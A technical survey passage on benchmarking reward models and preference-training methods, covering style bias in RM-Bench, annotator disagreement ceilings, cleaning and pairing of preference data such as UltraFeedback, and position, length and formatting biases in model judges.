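Skywork had the best average on RM-Bench in 2024 but scored below chance on the Hard pairs, including only 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code. BTRM and SOLAR have almost the same average, but BTRM favours elaborate answers and SOLAR favours plain ones. Anyone using RM-Bench should therefore report the scores for all three difficulty levels as well as the average.

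The styles don't match perfectly. In the chat questions, the detailed wrong answers average 406 tokens and the right ones 351, so a preference for length also lowers the Normal score. Summarising a wrong answer may also remove the detail that made it wrong.

RewardBench 2 can miss a strong style bias. Wang, Donoway and Murfet trained a reward model on Gemma 2 9B that scored 77.4% on RewardBench 2 but only 42.4% on RM-Bench's Hard pairs. They then reweighted the training pairs to reduce the model's reliance on style, using RM-Bench itself to work out the weights. The Hard score rose by 14.2 points and the Easy score fell by 14.0. The RM-Bench average fell by only 0.4 points and the RewardBench 2 score by only 1.4.

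The new weights also made the reward model much worse on the harmless requests that sound dangerous. For these requests, the good answers are long and the bad ones are short refusals, so a reward model that has learned to penalize length makes more mistakes. The safety category in RewardBench 2 would probably not reveal this problem, because its good answers are refusals.

Testers can also run these tests on DPO-trained models, but they need the reference model too. Liu and colleagues found that the RM-Bench accuracy of a DPO model trained on Nectar, a preference data set, fell from 58.8% to 44.6% when they left the reference model out.

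### Correct answers or preferred answers

Researchers disagree about whether the better answer in a test pair should be the correct one or the one people prefer. Malik and colleagues chose correctness because votes are subjective, and a test built on them rewards matching the voters' tastes. Correctness labels also don't depend on style. On PPE's correctness set, for example, always picking the longer answer scores 46%, slightly worse than guessing.

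Votes have the advantage of covering what people actually ask. A program can check a sum but not whether advice is tactful, so a test limited to answers a program can check leaves out many of the qualities that developers use preference training to improve. People may also have good reasons to prefer a longer answer, such as needing the explanation it includes.

The choice between correctness labels and votes can change which reward model scores higher. Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B, trained to resist shortcuts such as length, scores 64% on PPE's correctness set, ahead of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B at 61%. On the votes, Skywork leads 62.4% to 59.1%, and OffsetBias falls just below a baseline that always picks the longer answer.

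Correctness and preference labels identify the same broken reward models but give less consistent rankings of the working ones, so it makes sense to report both. Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.93 between the PPE correctness and preference sets across 17 reward models. But three of the 17 were deliberately bad models trained on reversed labels, which almost any test would rank last. Without those three, the correlation falls to about 0.63.

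### Annotator agreement as a ceiling

If people disagree about which answer is better, no reward model can match every vote. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, put agreement between annotators at about 63% for Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. The ceiling for a reward model can be higher than that, because it can always choose the more popular answer. If a share $p$ of people prefer that answer, then

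$$P(\text{two people agree}) = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \qquad \text{best possible accuracy} = p.$$

If $p$ is the same for every pair, an agreement rate of 63% implies that $p$ is about 0.755, so a perfect reward model would match about 75.5% of single votes. But if people are unanimous on 26% of pairs and split evenly on the rest, they also agree 63% of the time, and the ceiling is only 63%. The agreement rate alone doesn't determine where in this range the ceiling lies.

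The best score on PPE's votes in the original tests was 68.6%, by a panel of language models. Each comparison has only one vote, so we can't tell from the data how close this is to the highest achievable score. Collecting several votes on even a few hundred pairs would help.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two data sets with several votes per pair. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has 12,000 with three to five each. Annotators preferred different answers on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where all the preferences were slight. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

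The researchers also read samples of these disagreements and labelled their causes, allowing more than one per pair. Length contributed to 38% of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, while errors in the answers contributed to only 14% and 24%. Other causes included formatting, vague prompts and different views about when a model should refuse.

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls disagreement noise when it comes from mistakes or unclear instructions, and signal when it comes from people's beliefs and experience. Extra votes help only with noise. If each annotator independently makes a mistake 25% of the time, the majority of three annotators is right 84% of the time, and the majority of five is right 90% of the time. But if 25% of people really prefer the other answer, extra votes only make the majority label more certain, and the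 minority's preference disappears from the data.

The annotators who know the most about a subject may lose a majority vote. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) describes a project on aggression in gang-related tweets, in which annotators from the communities concerned judged some posts differently from graduate students. On an ordinary crowdsourcing site, too few annotators would come from those communities to win the vote.

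Reward models trained on majority labels can be nearly as confident about divisive pairs as about clear ones. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on HelpSteer2 to predict ratings on a 5-point scale. Its predicted gap between the two answers averaged 1.57 points when annotators agreed, and 1.34 when some strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other. A test that uses majority labels would count many of the confident predictions on divisive pairs as correct.

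A designer can drop pairs with split votes, as the public version of HelpSteer2 does where disagreement is greatest. This gives cleaner labels but leaves out the pairs where values differ. Keeping the individual votes is more informative, because the designer can then report accuracy on unanimous pairs and separately check whether the reward model gives smaller score gaps on split ones. If a product needs one fixed policy, for example on medical advice, a written rubric at least makes clear whose preference the label represents.

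### Which tests still separate good reward models

*Skill-RM* (2026) compares reward models on RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, a small set of difficult pairs with correctness labels. The table gives some of its results from June 2026.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-RM (Qwen3.5-27B) | 85.0 | 91.5 | 82.1 |
| Skill-RM (Qwen3.5-122B) | 82.9 | 84.2 | 85.2 |
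| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.2 | 82.6 | 73.4 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 76.5 | 75.4 | 70.2 |

Because the benchmarks have different guessing rates, it helps to compare how much of the distance from guessing to 100% each top score covers. The top score covers about 80% of that distance on RewardBench 2, 86% on RM-Bench and 70% on JudgeBench. JudgeBench therefore has the most room for improvement, but it is small, so narrow leads on it are unreliable. The original RewardBench is of little use for comparing leading models, which already score at least 20 points higher on it than on RewardBench 2.

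RewardBench 2 leaves more room for improvement in some categories than in others. Malik and colleagues report best scores of 98.4% for focus and 96.9% for safety, but only 66.3% for precise instructions. Strong reward models now differ mainly in the harder categories, so the overall average, which weights all six categories equally, understates the differences between these models.

RM-Bench's top average has risen from 70.1% in 2024 to 92.8%, leaving little room to compare the best reward models. It still separates weaker ones well. For example, INF-ORM and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B are 7.2 points apart on RM-Bench but only 1.7 points apart on RewardBench 2.

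## Preparing the training preferences, and how that changes the results

A test pair needs a known better answer, but most training pairs have only a label from a person or model. Pre-processing is everything done to those labels between collection and training. Researchers turn scores into pairs, remove duplicates and weak prompts, drop or reverse labels they doubt, and format the text for the model. These steps can change every method's score, and some can change which method ranks first.

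### Turning scores into pairs

Many data sets contain a score for each answer instead of votes between answers. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 scored four answers per prompt for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Someone then has to decide which answers to pair, for example when the four score 9, 7, 7 and 4.

| Rule | Resulting pairs (chosen–rejected) |
|---|---|
| Best against worst | 9–4 |
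| Every pair except ties | 9–7, 9–7, 9–4, 7–4, 7–4 |
| Gap of 2 or 3 | 9–7, 9–7, 7–4, 7–4 |
| Gap of 2 or 3, chosen answer at least 8 | 9–7, 9–7 |

In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested such choices by varying the annotations, prompts and answer pairs one at a time. They started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model after SFT and collected answers from it and 16 other open models. Llama 3.1 70B scored the answers from 0 to 9, and most experiments trained on 30,000 pairs with plain DPO.

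Pairs with a gap of 2 or 3 worked best, giving average benchmark scores 1.3 points higher than pairs with a gap of 1 and 5.4 points higher than pairs with a gap of 4 or more. The level of the answers' scores mattered even more. With the same mix of gaps, pairs whose chosen answer scored 8 or 9 beat pairs whose chosen answer scored 6 or less by 9.4 points. Pairing the best answer with the worst produces the largest gaps, so it may be a poor default.

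Results also depend on which model wrote the answers. Pairing an answer from the model being trained with one from another model worked better than using only one kind of answer, as long as the trained model's own answers were sometimes chosen and sometimes rejected. When they were always rejected, the average score on three benchmarks was 15.9, below the starting model's 16.9. The average was 23.4 when they were always chosen and 29.4 with a mixture. He et al. suspect that keeping the model's own answers on one side let it learn superficial signs of who wrote an answer.

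Benchmarks need a separate rule for ties. Dropping them works for DPO, which needs one answer in each pair to be better. But KTO could use two answers that both score 9 as two good examples, so dropping ties removes data that only KTO could have used.

The scoring method affects how many near-ties become training pairs. He et al. found that using the annotator model's single most likely score worked 1.9 points better than averaging five sampled scores, although averaging usually reduces noise. They attribute the gain to the single score's consistency. Another possible reason is that whole-number scores often tie and form no pair, while averages such as 7.4 and 7.2 turn a near-tie into a training pair.

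Finally, they added their best choices one after another, with 14,000 pairs at each step.

| Training data | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No preference training | 34.0 |
| Pairs from scoring two answers together | 40.4 |
| Each answer scored on its own | 42.2 |
| + gap of 2 or 3 | 42.6 |
| + higher-scoring answers | 44.0 |
| + the model's own answers mixed with others | 44.6 |
| + prompts whose answers differ little in score | 45.7 |

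The choices raised the average score across the five benchmarks by 5.3 points over the first version of the data. By comparison, Ivison and colleagues found that switching from DPO to PPO added 0.7 points on average, though on different benchmarks. About 85% of the 5.3-point gain came from the three chat benchmarks, MT-Bench, WildBench and Arena-Hard. Scores on the other two, which mostly test skills such as mathematics, coding and reasoning, rose by 1.6 and 2.3 points.

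### Known errors in UltraFeedback

Many comparisons of alignment methods train on UltraFeedback, so its faults affect many published rankings. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, note that its chosen and rejected answers sometimes have the same score, which makes the preference label arbitrary.

Other labels are wrong. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, describe a prompt that asks for only a short answer naming the singer of a song in the film *Overboard*. The correct answer is LaVern Baker. A response that gave exactly that answer scored 2.75, while one that named Cher and then continued into another quiz question scored 3.25.

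Lee and colleagues found this case by scoring every answer on its similarity to an answer by GPT-4o and looking for prompts where these scores disagreed with the original ones. To test whether the new scores could correct the labels, they trained models on the 1% of prompts with the worst disagreement. The new labels raised the win rate on MT-Bench from 25.6% to 28.8% with DPO, but lowered it from 30.9% to 28.1% with SimPO, so relabelling isn't clearly an improvement. Scoring by similarity to GPT-4o also penalises a correct answer that GPT-4o would have worded differently.

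Ivison and colleagues tested a simpler fix, which was to average the separate ratings instead of using the overall one. Two experiments reported as using UltraFeedback may therefore have used different training labels.

### Duplicates and filters

Open preference data sets often include data from one another. TuluDPO, with about 273,000 pairs, already includes much of UltraFeedback, so merging the two gives the shared prompts double weight. Exact matching of whole pairs can miss this overlap, because the same prompt may appear with different answers. If the preferred answers in the two copies are of different kinds, they also train the model in opposite directions.

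Djuhera and colleagues merged five data sets and removed duplicate prompts. They then kept a pair only if a language model rated the prompt good or excellent and harder than "very easy", and a reward model scored the chosen answer above the rejected one. They also dropped the pairs whose chosen answers had the lowest rewards.

A Llama model trained on the resulting 170,000 pairs averaged 54.2 on 14 benchmarks, barely above the 54.0 it averaged with TuluDPO. Scores for code and instruction-following fell, probably because the filters had removed useful examples. The researchers then added back pairs on mathematics, code, reasoning and factual questions. The final mixture, UltraMix, has 190,000 pairs and raised the average to 56.0. It also beat each of the five original data sets on all eight models tested.

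This is good evidence that a smaller set can beat a larger one, but the reported gain is probably too high because the researchers adjusted the recipe after seeing results on the same 14 benchmarks. They also attribute the last 0.7 points of Llama's gain to 3,000 extra pairs. But their breakdown by source implies that the number of UltraFeedback pairs fell from about 17,000 to 8,400 at that step, so more than 3,000 pairs must have changed.

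A filter can also favour one alignment method over another. Lee and colleagues divided UltraFeedback into thirds and trained Llama 3 8B on each with DPO and SimPO. The table gives the win rates on AlpacaEval.

| Training data | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Random third | 13.5% | 4.9% |
| Answers with very different scores | 8.6% | 4.2% |
| Answers with similar, low scores | 11.6% | 5.2% |
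| Answers with similar, high scores | 17.7% | 25.2% |
| Everything | 18.2% | 17.5% |

DPO leads on every training set except the one with similar, high scores, where SimPO leads by 7.5 points. On that set, SimPO also has a higher win rate on the other two benchmarks, but it doesn't lead when the starting model is Mistral 7B. Lee and colleagues repeated the runs in one column with three seeds and found standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.9 points on AlpacaEval. They call these runs SimPO in the text, but the numbers match DPO's, so SimPO's 25.2% appears to come from a single run. On a random third of the data, SimPO hardly improved on the untrained model, which suggests its settings were too weak for so few pairs.

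### When a reward model disagrees with the label

Djuhera and colleagues checked the labels with FsfairX, a reward model based on Llama 3 8B. It agreed with only 70 to 80% of the labels in TuluDPO, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2 and a mixture named after the ORPO method. It agreed more often on the fifth data set, which pairs working code with code containing planted bugs. They treat the disagreements as faults in the data, but the reward model makes mistakes too. It also isn't fully independent, since UltraFeedback was part of its training data.

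The agreement rate alone can't show which side is wrong. Suppose they agree on 75% of pairs and make their mistakes independently. The accuracy of the labels then depends on the accuracy of the reward model:

| | Reward model right 80% of the time | Reward model right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the original labels | 91.7% | 81.3% |
| Disagreements in which the label is right | 73% | 33% |
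| Accuracy after removing disputed pairs | 97.8% | 97.5% |
| Accuracy after flipping disputed labels | 80% | 90% |

Removal improves the labels in both cases but discards a quarter of the data. Flipping helps only if the reward model is more accurate than the original labels. Neither method corrects errors that the reward model and the original labels share, such as a preference for longer answers. Some pairs have no error to find because people disagree about which answer is better.

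A labeller with a higher benchmark score doesn't always produce better training data. He et al. labelled the same answers with a reward model that scored 94.3 on RewardBench and with Llama 3.1 70B, which scored 84.0. Training on Llama's labels gave results 1.4 points better.

Djuhera and colleagues also tested the filter on HelpSteer3, a newer data set. Removing the pairs where the reward model disagreed raised scores on two groups of benchmarks by 0.3 to 0.5 points. Keeping only the pairs with the largest reward gaps lowered those scores by 0.2 to 1.5 points.

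The harm from wrong labels depends on whether they are random or one-sided. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, derive the reward gap between answers A and B that DPO ideally learns:

$$u^* = \log\frac{q}{1-q}, \qquad q = (1-\varepsilon_0)\,\eta + \varepsilon_1(1-\eta).$$

Here $\eta$ is the true share of preferences for A, $\varepsilon_0$ is the chance that an error turns a vote for A into a vote for B, and $\varepsilon_1$ is the chance of the opposite error. If 90% of people prefer A, the correct gap is 2.20. Random errors in 20% of votes lower $q$ to 0.74 and the gap to 1.05, but A stays ahead. Now suppose 60% prefer A, the shorter answer, but annotators wrongly choose the longer answer in 30% of the cases where A should win. Then $q$ is 0.42, the gap changes from +0.41 to −0.32, and DPO learns to prefer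 the worse answer.

Some methods account for wrong labels through the loss function. Conservative DPO softens the labels, and rDPO reweights the loss to cancel the expected effect of errors. A benchmark that uses only cleaned data removes many of the errors these methods were designed to handle, so it may understate their value. Testing every method on both the raw and the cleaned data avoids this.

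### Thirteen cleaning methods compared

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, introduced PrefCleanBench, a benchmark for the cleaning methods themselves. It applies 13 of them to four data sets: Anthropic's HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2 and PKU-SafeRLHF, which covers harmful requests. The methods find doubtful pairs in five main ways:

- GPT-4o scores both answers, and a label is doubtful if the rejected answer scores higher.
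- Eight reward models trained on the data set itself measure the gap between the answers, and the pairs with the smallest gaps are doubtful.
- Six public reward models vote, and a label is doubtful if all six, or a majority, prefer the rejected answer.
- A language model tags the prompts by topic and intent, and only about 6,000 prompts with many tags or varied tags remain.
- Llama 3 8B measures how much the prompt helps to predict the answer. One version looks at the chosen answer alone, and another compares the two answers.

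For each cleaned data set, Yeh and Li fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the chosen answers and then applied DPO. GPT-4o compared the resulting model's answers to 200 prompts with those of a model trained on the uncleaned data. A separate reward model scored the answers. Each cell below gives the share of wins and ties, followed by the average reward.

| Cleaning method | HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF | UltraFeedback | HelpSteer2 |
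|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – / 6.001 | – / 6.318 | – / 4.109 | – / 6.509 |
| GPT-4o, remove | 0.490 / 6.113 | 0.730 / 6.928 | 0.675 / 4.189 | 0.470 / 5.657 |
| GPT-4o, flip | 0.570 / 5.766 | 0.625 / 5.745 | 0.585 / 3.991 | 0.515 / 5.300 |
| Reward gap, remove | 0.680 / 6.333 | 0.665 / 6.482 | 0.680 / 3.889 | 0.635 / 6.534 |
| Reward gap, flip | 0.520 / 5.248 | 0.645 / 6.125 | 0.690 / 4.114 | 0.465 / 5.207 |
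| Unanimous vote, remove | 0.615 / 6.278 | 0.525 / 3.273 | 0.630 / 4.050 | 0.520 / 5.211 |
| Unanimous vote, flip | 0.625 / 6.842 | 0.555 / 3.201 | 0.630 / 4.020 | 0.420 / 5.371 |
| Majority vote, remove | 0.705 / 7.287 | 0.770 / 8.478 | 0.650 / 4.253 | 0.750 / 6.834 |
| Majority vote, flip | 0.695 / 7.010 | 0.550 / 3.179 | 0.635 / 4.028 | 0.495 / 5.458 |
| Many tags | 0.760 / 6.720 | 0.780 / 7.034 | 0.635 / 4.001 | 0.550 / 6.518 |
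| Varied tags | 0.695 / 6.770 | 0.710 / 7.174 | 0.635 / 3.905 | 0.625 / 6.682 |
| Prediction, chosen answer, remove | 0.385 / 3.972 | 0.675 / 6.244 | 0.580 / 3.843 | 0.530 / 5.826 |
| Prediction, both answers, remove | 0.730 / 5.817 | 0.770 / 7.105 | 0.690 / 3.992 | 0.650 / 6.750 |
| Prediction, both answers, flip | 0.565 / 5.327 | 0.660 / 5.228 | 0.650 / 4.065 | 0.475 / 5.496 |

Removing pairs by majority vote gives the highest average reward on all four data sets. Five of the approaches have both a removing and a flipping version, and removing gives the higher reward in 16 of the 20 comparisons across the data sets. Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had marked as doubtful. Many had useless prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions without any product data, and flipping the label can't fix those pairs.

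### How strong the PrefCleanBench evidence is

Counting ties as wins makes the cleaned data look better than it is. If two models are equally good and a share $t$ of comparisons are ties, each model wins half of the rest, so the share of wins and ties is

$$\frac{1-t}{2} + t = \frac{1+t}{2}.$$

Yeh and Li don't report the share of ties, so a reader can't tell what score would mean no difference. If 30% of comparisons were ties, two equal models would each score 0.65, give or take about 0.07 for sampling error with 200 prompts. Nearly every UltraFeedback score in the table would then be compatible with no effect.

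The average rewards support this suspicion. Of the 52 win-or-tie scores, 45 are above 0.5, but cleaning raised the average reward in only 22 of the 52 cases. On UltraFeedback, removing pairs with small reward gaps gives a win-or-tie score of 0.680, even though the average reward falls from 4.109 to 3.889.

Each figure also appears to come from a single training run. In answer to a standard question about statistical significance, Yeh and Li point to scores from two other reward models, which show whether graders agree but not how much the results vary between seeds. Some results suggest that this variation is large. Removal by unanimous vote deletes only some of the pairs that removal by majority vote deletes. Yet on PKU-SafeRLHF, removal by unanimous vote cut the average reward from 6.318 to 3.273, while removal by majority vote raised it to 8.478. A failed training run is one possible explanation.

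For the reward-gap method and some of the prediction methods, the researchers tried removing or flipping 10, 20, 30 and 40% of pairs and reported the best result. Picking the best of four equally good versions would add about 0.035 to the win-or-tie score by luck alone. The measure used to pick the best result also seems to vary between datasets. The removal rate reported for the reward-gap method has the best win-or-tie score but not the best reward on UltraFeedback, and the best reward but not the best win-or-tie score on PKU-SafeRLHF.

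Reward models both clean the data and grade the results. The main grader wasn't among the six reward models that voted in the cleaning, but it may score responses similarly. GPT-4o also does both jobs, with the same instructions, although the cleaning method that uses it did poorly on two data sets. When one of the two alternative graders scored the results, the uncleaned UltraFeedback beat all 13 cleaned versions.

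The SFT stage also used the cleaned data, so each cleaning method changed the starting model as well as the preference pairs. The two tag methods keep about 6,000 prompts, roughly 4% of HH-RLHF, so they also shorten training drastically. A control that removes the same number of pairs at random would show whether the choice of pairs matters, but PrefCleanBench doesn't include one.

The result for removal by majority vote is still fairly convincing because the average reward rose in 30 of 32 cases when Yeh and Li repeated the experiment with eight alignment methods on the four data sets.

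### How cleaning reorders the alignment methods

One of the two exceptions changes a ranking greatly. The table shows average rewards on HelpSteer2, with each method's rank in brackets. AOT and SLiC are two more methods that learn from preference pairs.

| Alignment method | Original data | Majority vote, remove | Many tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 6.920 (1) | 4.305 (8) | 6.508 (5) |
| ORPO | 6.864 (2) | 7.086 (1) | 6.833 (1) |
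| IPO | 6.581 (3) | 6.760 (3) | 6.775 (2) |
| DPO | 6.509 (4) | 6.834 (2) | 6.518 (4) |
| KTO | 6.188 (5) | 6.258 (5) | 6.389 (6) |
| SLiC | 6.055 (6) | 6.293 (4) | 6.530 (3) |
| AOT | 5.851 (7) | 6.236 (6) | 6.258 (8) |
| rDPO | 5.811 (8) | 6.155 (7) | 6.298 (7) |

Majority-vote cleaning moves CPO from first place to last and DPO from fourth to second, so a benchmark's ranking of these methods depends on whether it uses the original or the cleaned data.

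The fall is suspicious, however, because the same cleaning raised CPO's reward on the other three data sets. On HelpSteer2, GPT-4o rated the CPO model trained on cleaned data at least as good as the one trained on the original data in 70.5% of comparisons, which is hard to reconcile with such a large drop in reward. Cleaning hardly changes the order of the other seven methods, although DPO overtakes IPO and SLiC overtakes KTO. Several more CPO runs with different seeds would show whether the interaction is real.

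### Selecting pairs against a random baseline

Some researchers use active selection, which means choosing the most informative pairs before paying for labels. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared one such method with random choice in online DPO. The active method first picked the prompts on which the model was least certain, then the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward. The study used four models with up to 7 billion parameters and several judges, including versions of GPT-5.

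Active selection brought no consistent gain in win rate over random selection and took about 20 times as long per round of selection and training. It did help prevent occasional collapses in scores on standard ability tests. When Gemma 2B was trained for harmlessness with one safety-focused reward model, random selection lowered its average score on these tests by 9.6 points, with a standard deviation of 15.9 between runs. With active selection, the average barely changed. Stronger models benefited much less from this protection.

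These results cover only one active method, and its tendency to choose pairs with large gaps may be part of the problem. He et al. got their worst results from such pairs, although they measured the gaps with an outside scorer and trained on stored answers.

Choosing stored pairs at random is also a strong baseline. In the three-seed DPO runs of Lee and colleagues, the third of UltraFeedback pairs with similar, high scores beat a random third on AlpacaEval by 16.8% to 13.2%. The win rates were 47.8% and 47.1% on MT-Bench, and 40.9% and 41.2% on Evol-Instruct, a set of more complex instructions. Both differences are well within the variation between seeds.

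### Chat format and truncation

Just before training, the code turns each conversation into a single string, with markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's turn begins. If these markers differ from the ones the starting model learned during SFT, preference training has to teach the new format as well as the preferences. If the marker that ends an answer is missing, the model may not learn to stop and may go on to write the user's next question.

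Formatting mistakes can affect alignment methods differently. Suppose the code wrongly counts the prompt as part of the answer. DPO uses only the difference between the two answers' log-ratios, and both answers share the same prompt, so the error cancels out. KTO scores each answer separately, so the error remains. SimPO divides by length, so adding the same prompt to a long and a short answer changes their averages by different amounts. A comparison could then show DPO ahead because the bug doesn't affect it.

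Truncation cuts off text beyond a fixed length. Yeh and Li limited training examples to 512 tokens. If a prompt has 200 tokens and an answer has 350, cutting from the end removes the last 38 tokens of the answer and the marker that ends it. If the chosen and rejected answers differ only in their conclusions, the cut can remove the reason for the label. Cutting from the start can instead remove the user's instructions.

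A length limit during testing causes similar problems. Yeh and Li stopped the trained models after 256 tokens, but all 17 models used by He and colleagues gave answers that averaged more than that. A judge may therefore see many unfinished answers, which puts methods that produce longer answers at a disadvantage. He and colleagues restricted their prompts to conversations of at most 4,096 tokens, which avoids most truncation but leaves the longest conversations out of the training data.

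## Scoring the answers of the trained models

After training, each method's model answers the test prompts and a judge scores the answers. The designer has to decide how the models generate answers, who judges them, and whether the judge compares two answers or scores each one alone. The designer also has to choose a comparison model and the number of judgements per prompt.

### Sampling answers and choosing a form of judgement

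A language model picks each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Every method's model should use the same temperature, length limit and chat format, because otherwise a difference in scores could come from the settings rather than the methods. Any tuning of the temperature counts towards a method's tuning budget. The benchmark also needs a rule for models that print their reasoning before the answer, since the reasoning may affect the judge's scores. The designer can remove the reasoning from all of these models' outputs before judging.

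Model judges are cheap enough to run on every prompt. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026), which presents a software package for running several benchmarks with interchangeable judges, reports a cost of $0.25 to $4.16 per 1,000 judgements. Human judges cost far more and have biases too. According to *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), fake references and rich formatting sway both people and model judges. It makes sense to have a model judge every pair and people check a random sample of them.

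The judge can compare two answers or give each one an absolute mark, which *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) calls direct assessment. Absolute marks scale better. Marking 10 models on 500 prompts takes 5,000 judgements, while comparing every pair of models takes 22,500. But a judge can mark consistently and still be inaccurate. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small models mark 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each. Llama 3 8B gave the same mark all three times for 97% of answers, and Qwen2.5 7B for 92%. Their marks correlated with the average human mark at only 0.28 and 0.34, and were 23 and 10 points too high on average. The answers came from a tiny model of the GPT-2 generation, so these figures may not hold for better answers.

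JudgeArena combines the two forms. The judge sees both answers and gives each a mark $s$ from 0 to 10, and the software converts the marks into a probability:

$$P(B \text{ is better}) = \sigma\big(0.3\,(s_B - s_A)\big).$$

When two answers are marked 9 and 8, the higher-marked answer gets a win probability of 57%, which rises to 94% when the marks are 10 and 1. Lushtaku and colleagues found that using these probabilities reproduced human ratings of 20 models more accurately than recording only the winner.

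### Which comparison model

Comparing every trained model with one fixed model takes fewer judgements than comparing every pair, but the choice of that fixed model matters about as much as the choice of judge. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) had five judges compare every pair among 22 models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard 2.0. They checked how well comparisons with a single model could reproduce a full ranking.

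OpenAI's o3, the strongest model, was a poor comparison model because it beat all the others on about 500 prompts, and those prompts don't help rank the others. Models from the middle of the ranking worked best. With DeepSeek-v3 as judge, the rank correlation with the all-pairs ranking was 0.96 when Gemma 3 27B was the comparison model and 0.82 when o3 was. The correlation with Chatbot Arena's human ranking differed by 0.18 to 0.31 between the best and worst comparison models, depending on the judge. Changing the judge changed that correlation by 0.18.

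What counts as the middle depends on the models under test. In experiments by Lushtaku and colleagues, the small open model Olmo-3-7B won 51% of comparisons on the original Arena-Hard but 13% on version 2.0, which has different prompts and stronger comparison models. Apertus-8B fell from 13% to 2%. If two alignment methods win 4% and 6% of comparisons, their results can differ on at most 10% of the prompts, and judging the rest does not help tell the methods apart.

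A benchmark of only two or three methods doesn't need an outside comparison model. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend comparing all pairs directly in that case, and comparing a new training method with the existing one it is meant to improve on. For two methods, direct comparison also halves the number of judgements. For a larger group, a DPO model trained from the same starting model is a natural comparison model, since its answers will be about as good as the others'. The results then support direct conclusions about how each method compares with DPO, but only indirect ones about how the other methods compare with each other.

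### Position bias

Some judges favour an answer because of its position, whether first or second. Norman, Rivera and Hughes measured this bias in 21 judge models (*Reliability without Validity*, June 2026). On MT-Bench, reversing the order changed the verdict on 3.5% of pairs for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 18.9% for Qwen 3 8B. On the harder pairs of JudgeBench, the range was 2% to 38%.

Putting the answers in random order stops position from favouring either method on average, but leaves some noise. Judging each pair in both orders removes the imbalance for every prompt, but doubles the number of judgements. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested judging in both orders with five judges, recording a tie whenever the two orders gave different winners. Agreement with human labels rose by 0.7 to 4.7 points on 400 MT-Bench pairs, but fell by 1.5 to 11.1 points on LLMBar, where the worse answer has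 some superficial appeal.

The loss on LLMBar comes mostly from how the test scores ties. One answer in each pair is always better, so a tie is always wrong. A win rate can instead give each side half a win when the verdict changes with the order of the answers, which on average gives the same result as judging each pair once in random order. Benchmark designers therefore have little reason to avoid judging both orders.

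### Length, formatting and tone

Randomizing the order of the answers works against position bias because the order then doesn't depend on the method. Length and formatting come from the trained model, so shuffling can't remove their influence.

Soumik measured both with pairs that an unbiased judge should call ties. In 50 pairs, one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long but with no new facts. In other pairs, the answers had the same content, but one used markdown formatting such as headings and lists. The scores below are the share of verdicts favoring the padded or formatted answer minus the share favoring the other.

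| Judge | Padded answer | Formatted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

People may like formatting too, so Soumik asked two annotators to compare the answers in 30 of the formatting pairs. The annotators chose the formatted answer 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73 to 97% of the time. The sample is very small, but the gap is large.

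Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges on ordinary MT-Bench answers and found almost no length bias. For every judge, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011. Differences in quality may outweigh length in these answers, while Soumik's pairs differed in little besides length. But even an unbiased judge should show some correlation, because fuller answers are often better. Values this close to zero may result from how the correlation was measured, so it is too early to treat length bias as solved.

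Tone also affects scores. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum et al., 2024) altered the answers of a Llama 3 8B model trained with DPO in several ways and rescored them on Arena-Hard. Making the answers sarcastic cut the score by 96%, compressing them cut it by 63%, and changing one important fact in each cut it by only 13%. These drops aren't strictly comparable, because the sarcastic answers were complete rewrites while the incorrect ones had only one claim changed. But an answer with a major error should lose far more often than these did.

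Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict reduces formatting bias a little. In Soumik's tests, it lowered the formatting score from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. Adding a rubric and judging the answers in both orders raised Claude's agreement with human labels on MT-Bench from 58.0% to 69.5%, but its formatting score rose to 0.73, so a judge can agree with people more often and still be more biased. Soumik recommends stripping the formatting or telling the judge to ignore it, but did not test either. Stripping also removes formatting that helps the reader, such as numbered steps in a recipe.

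### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

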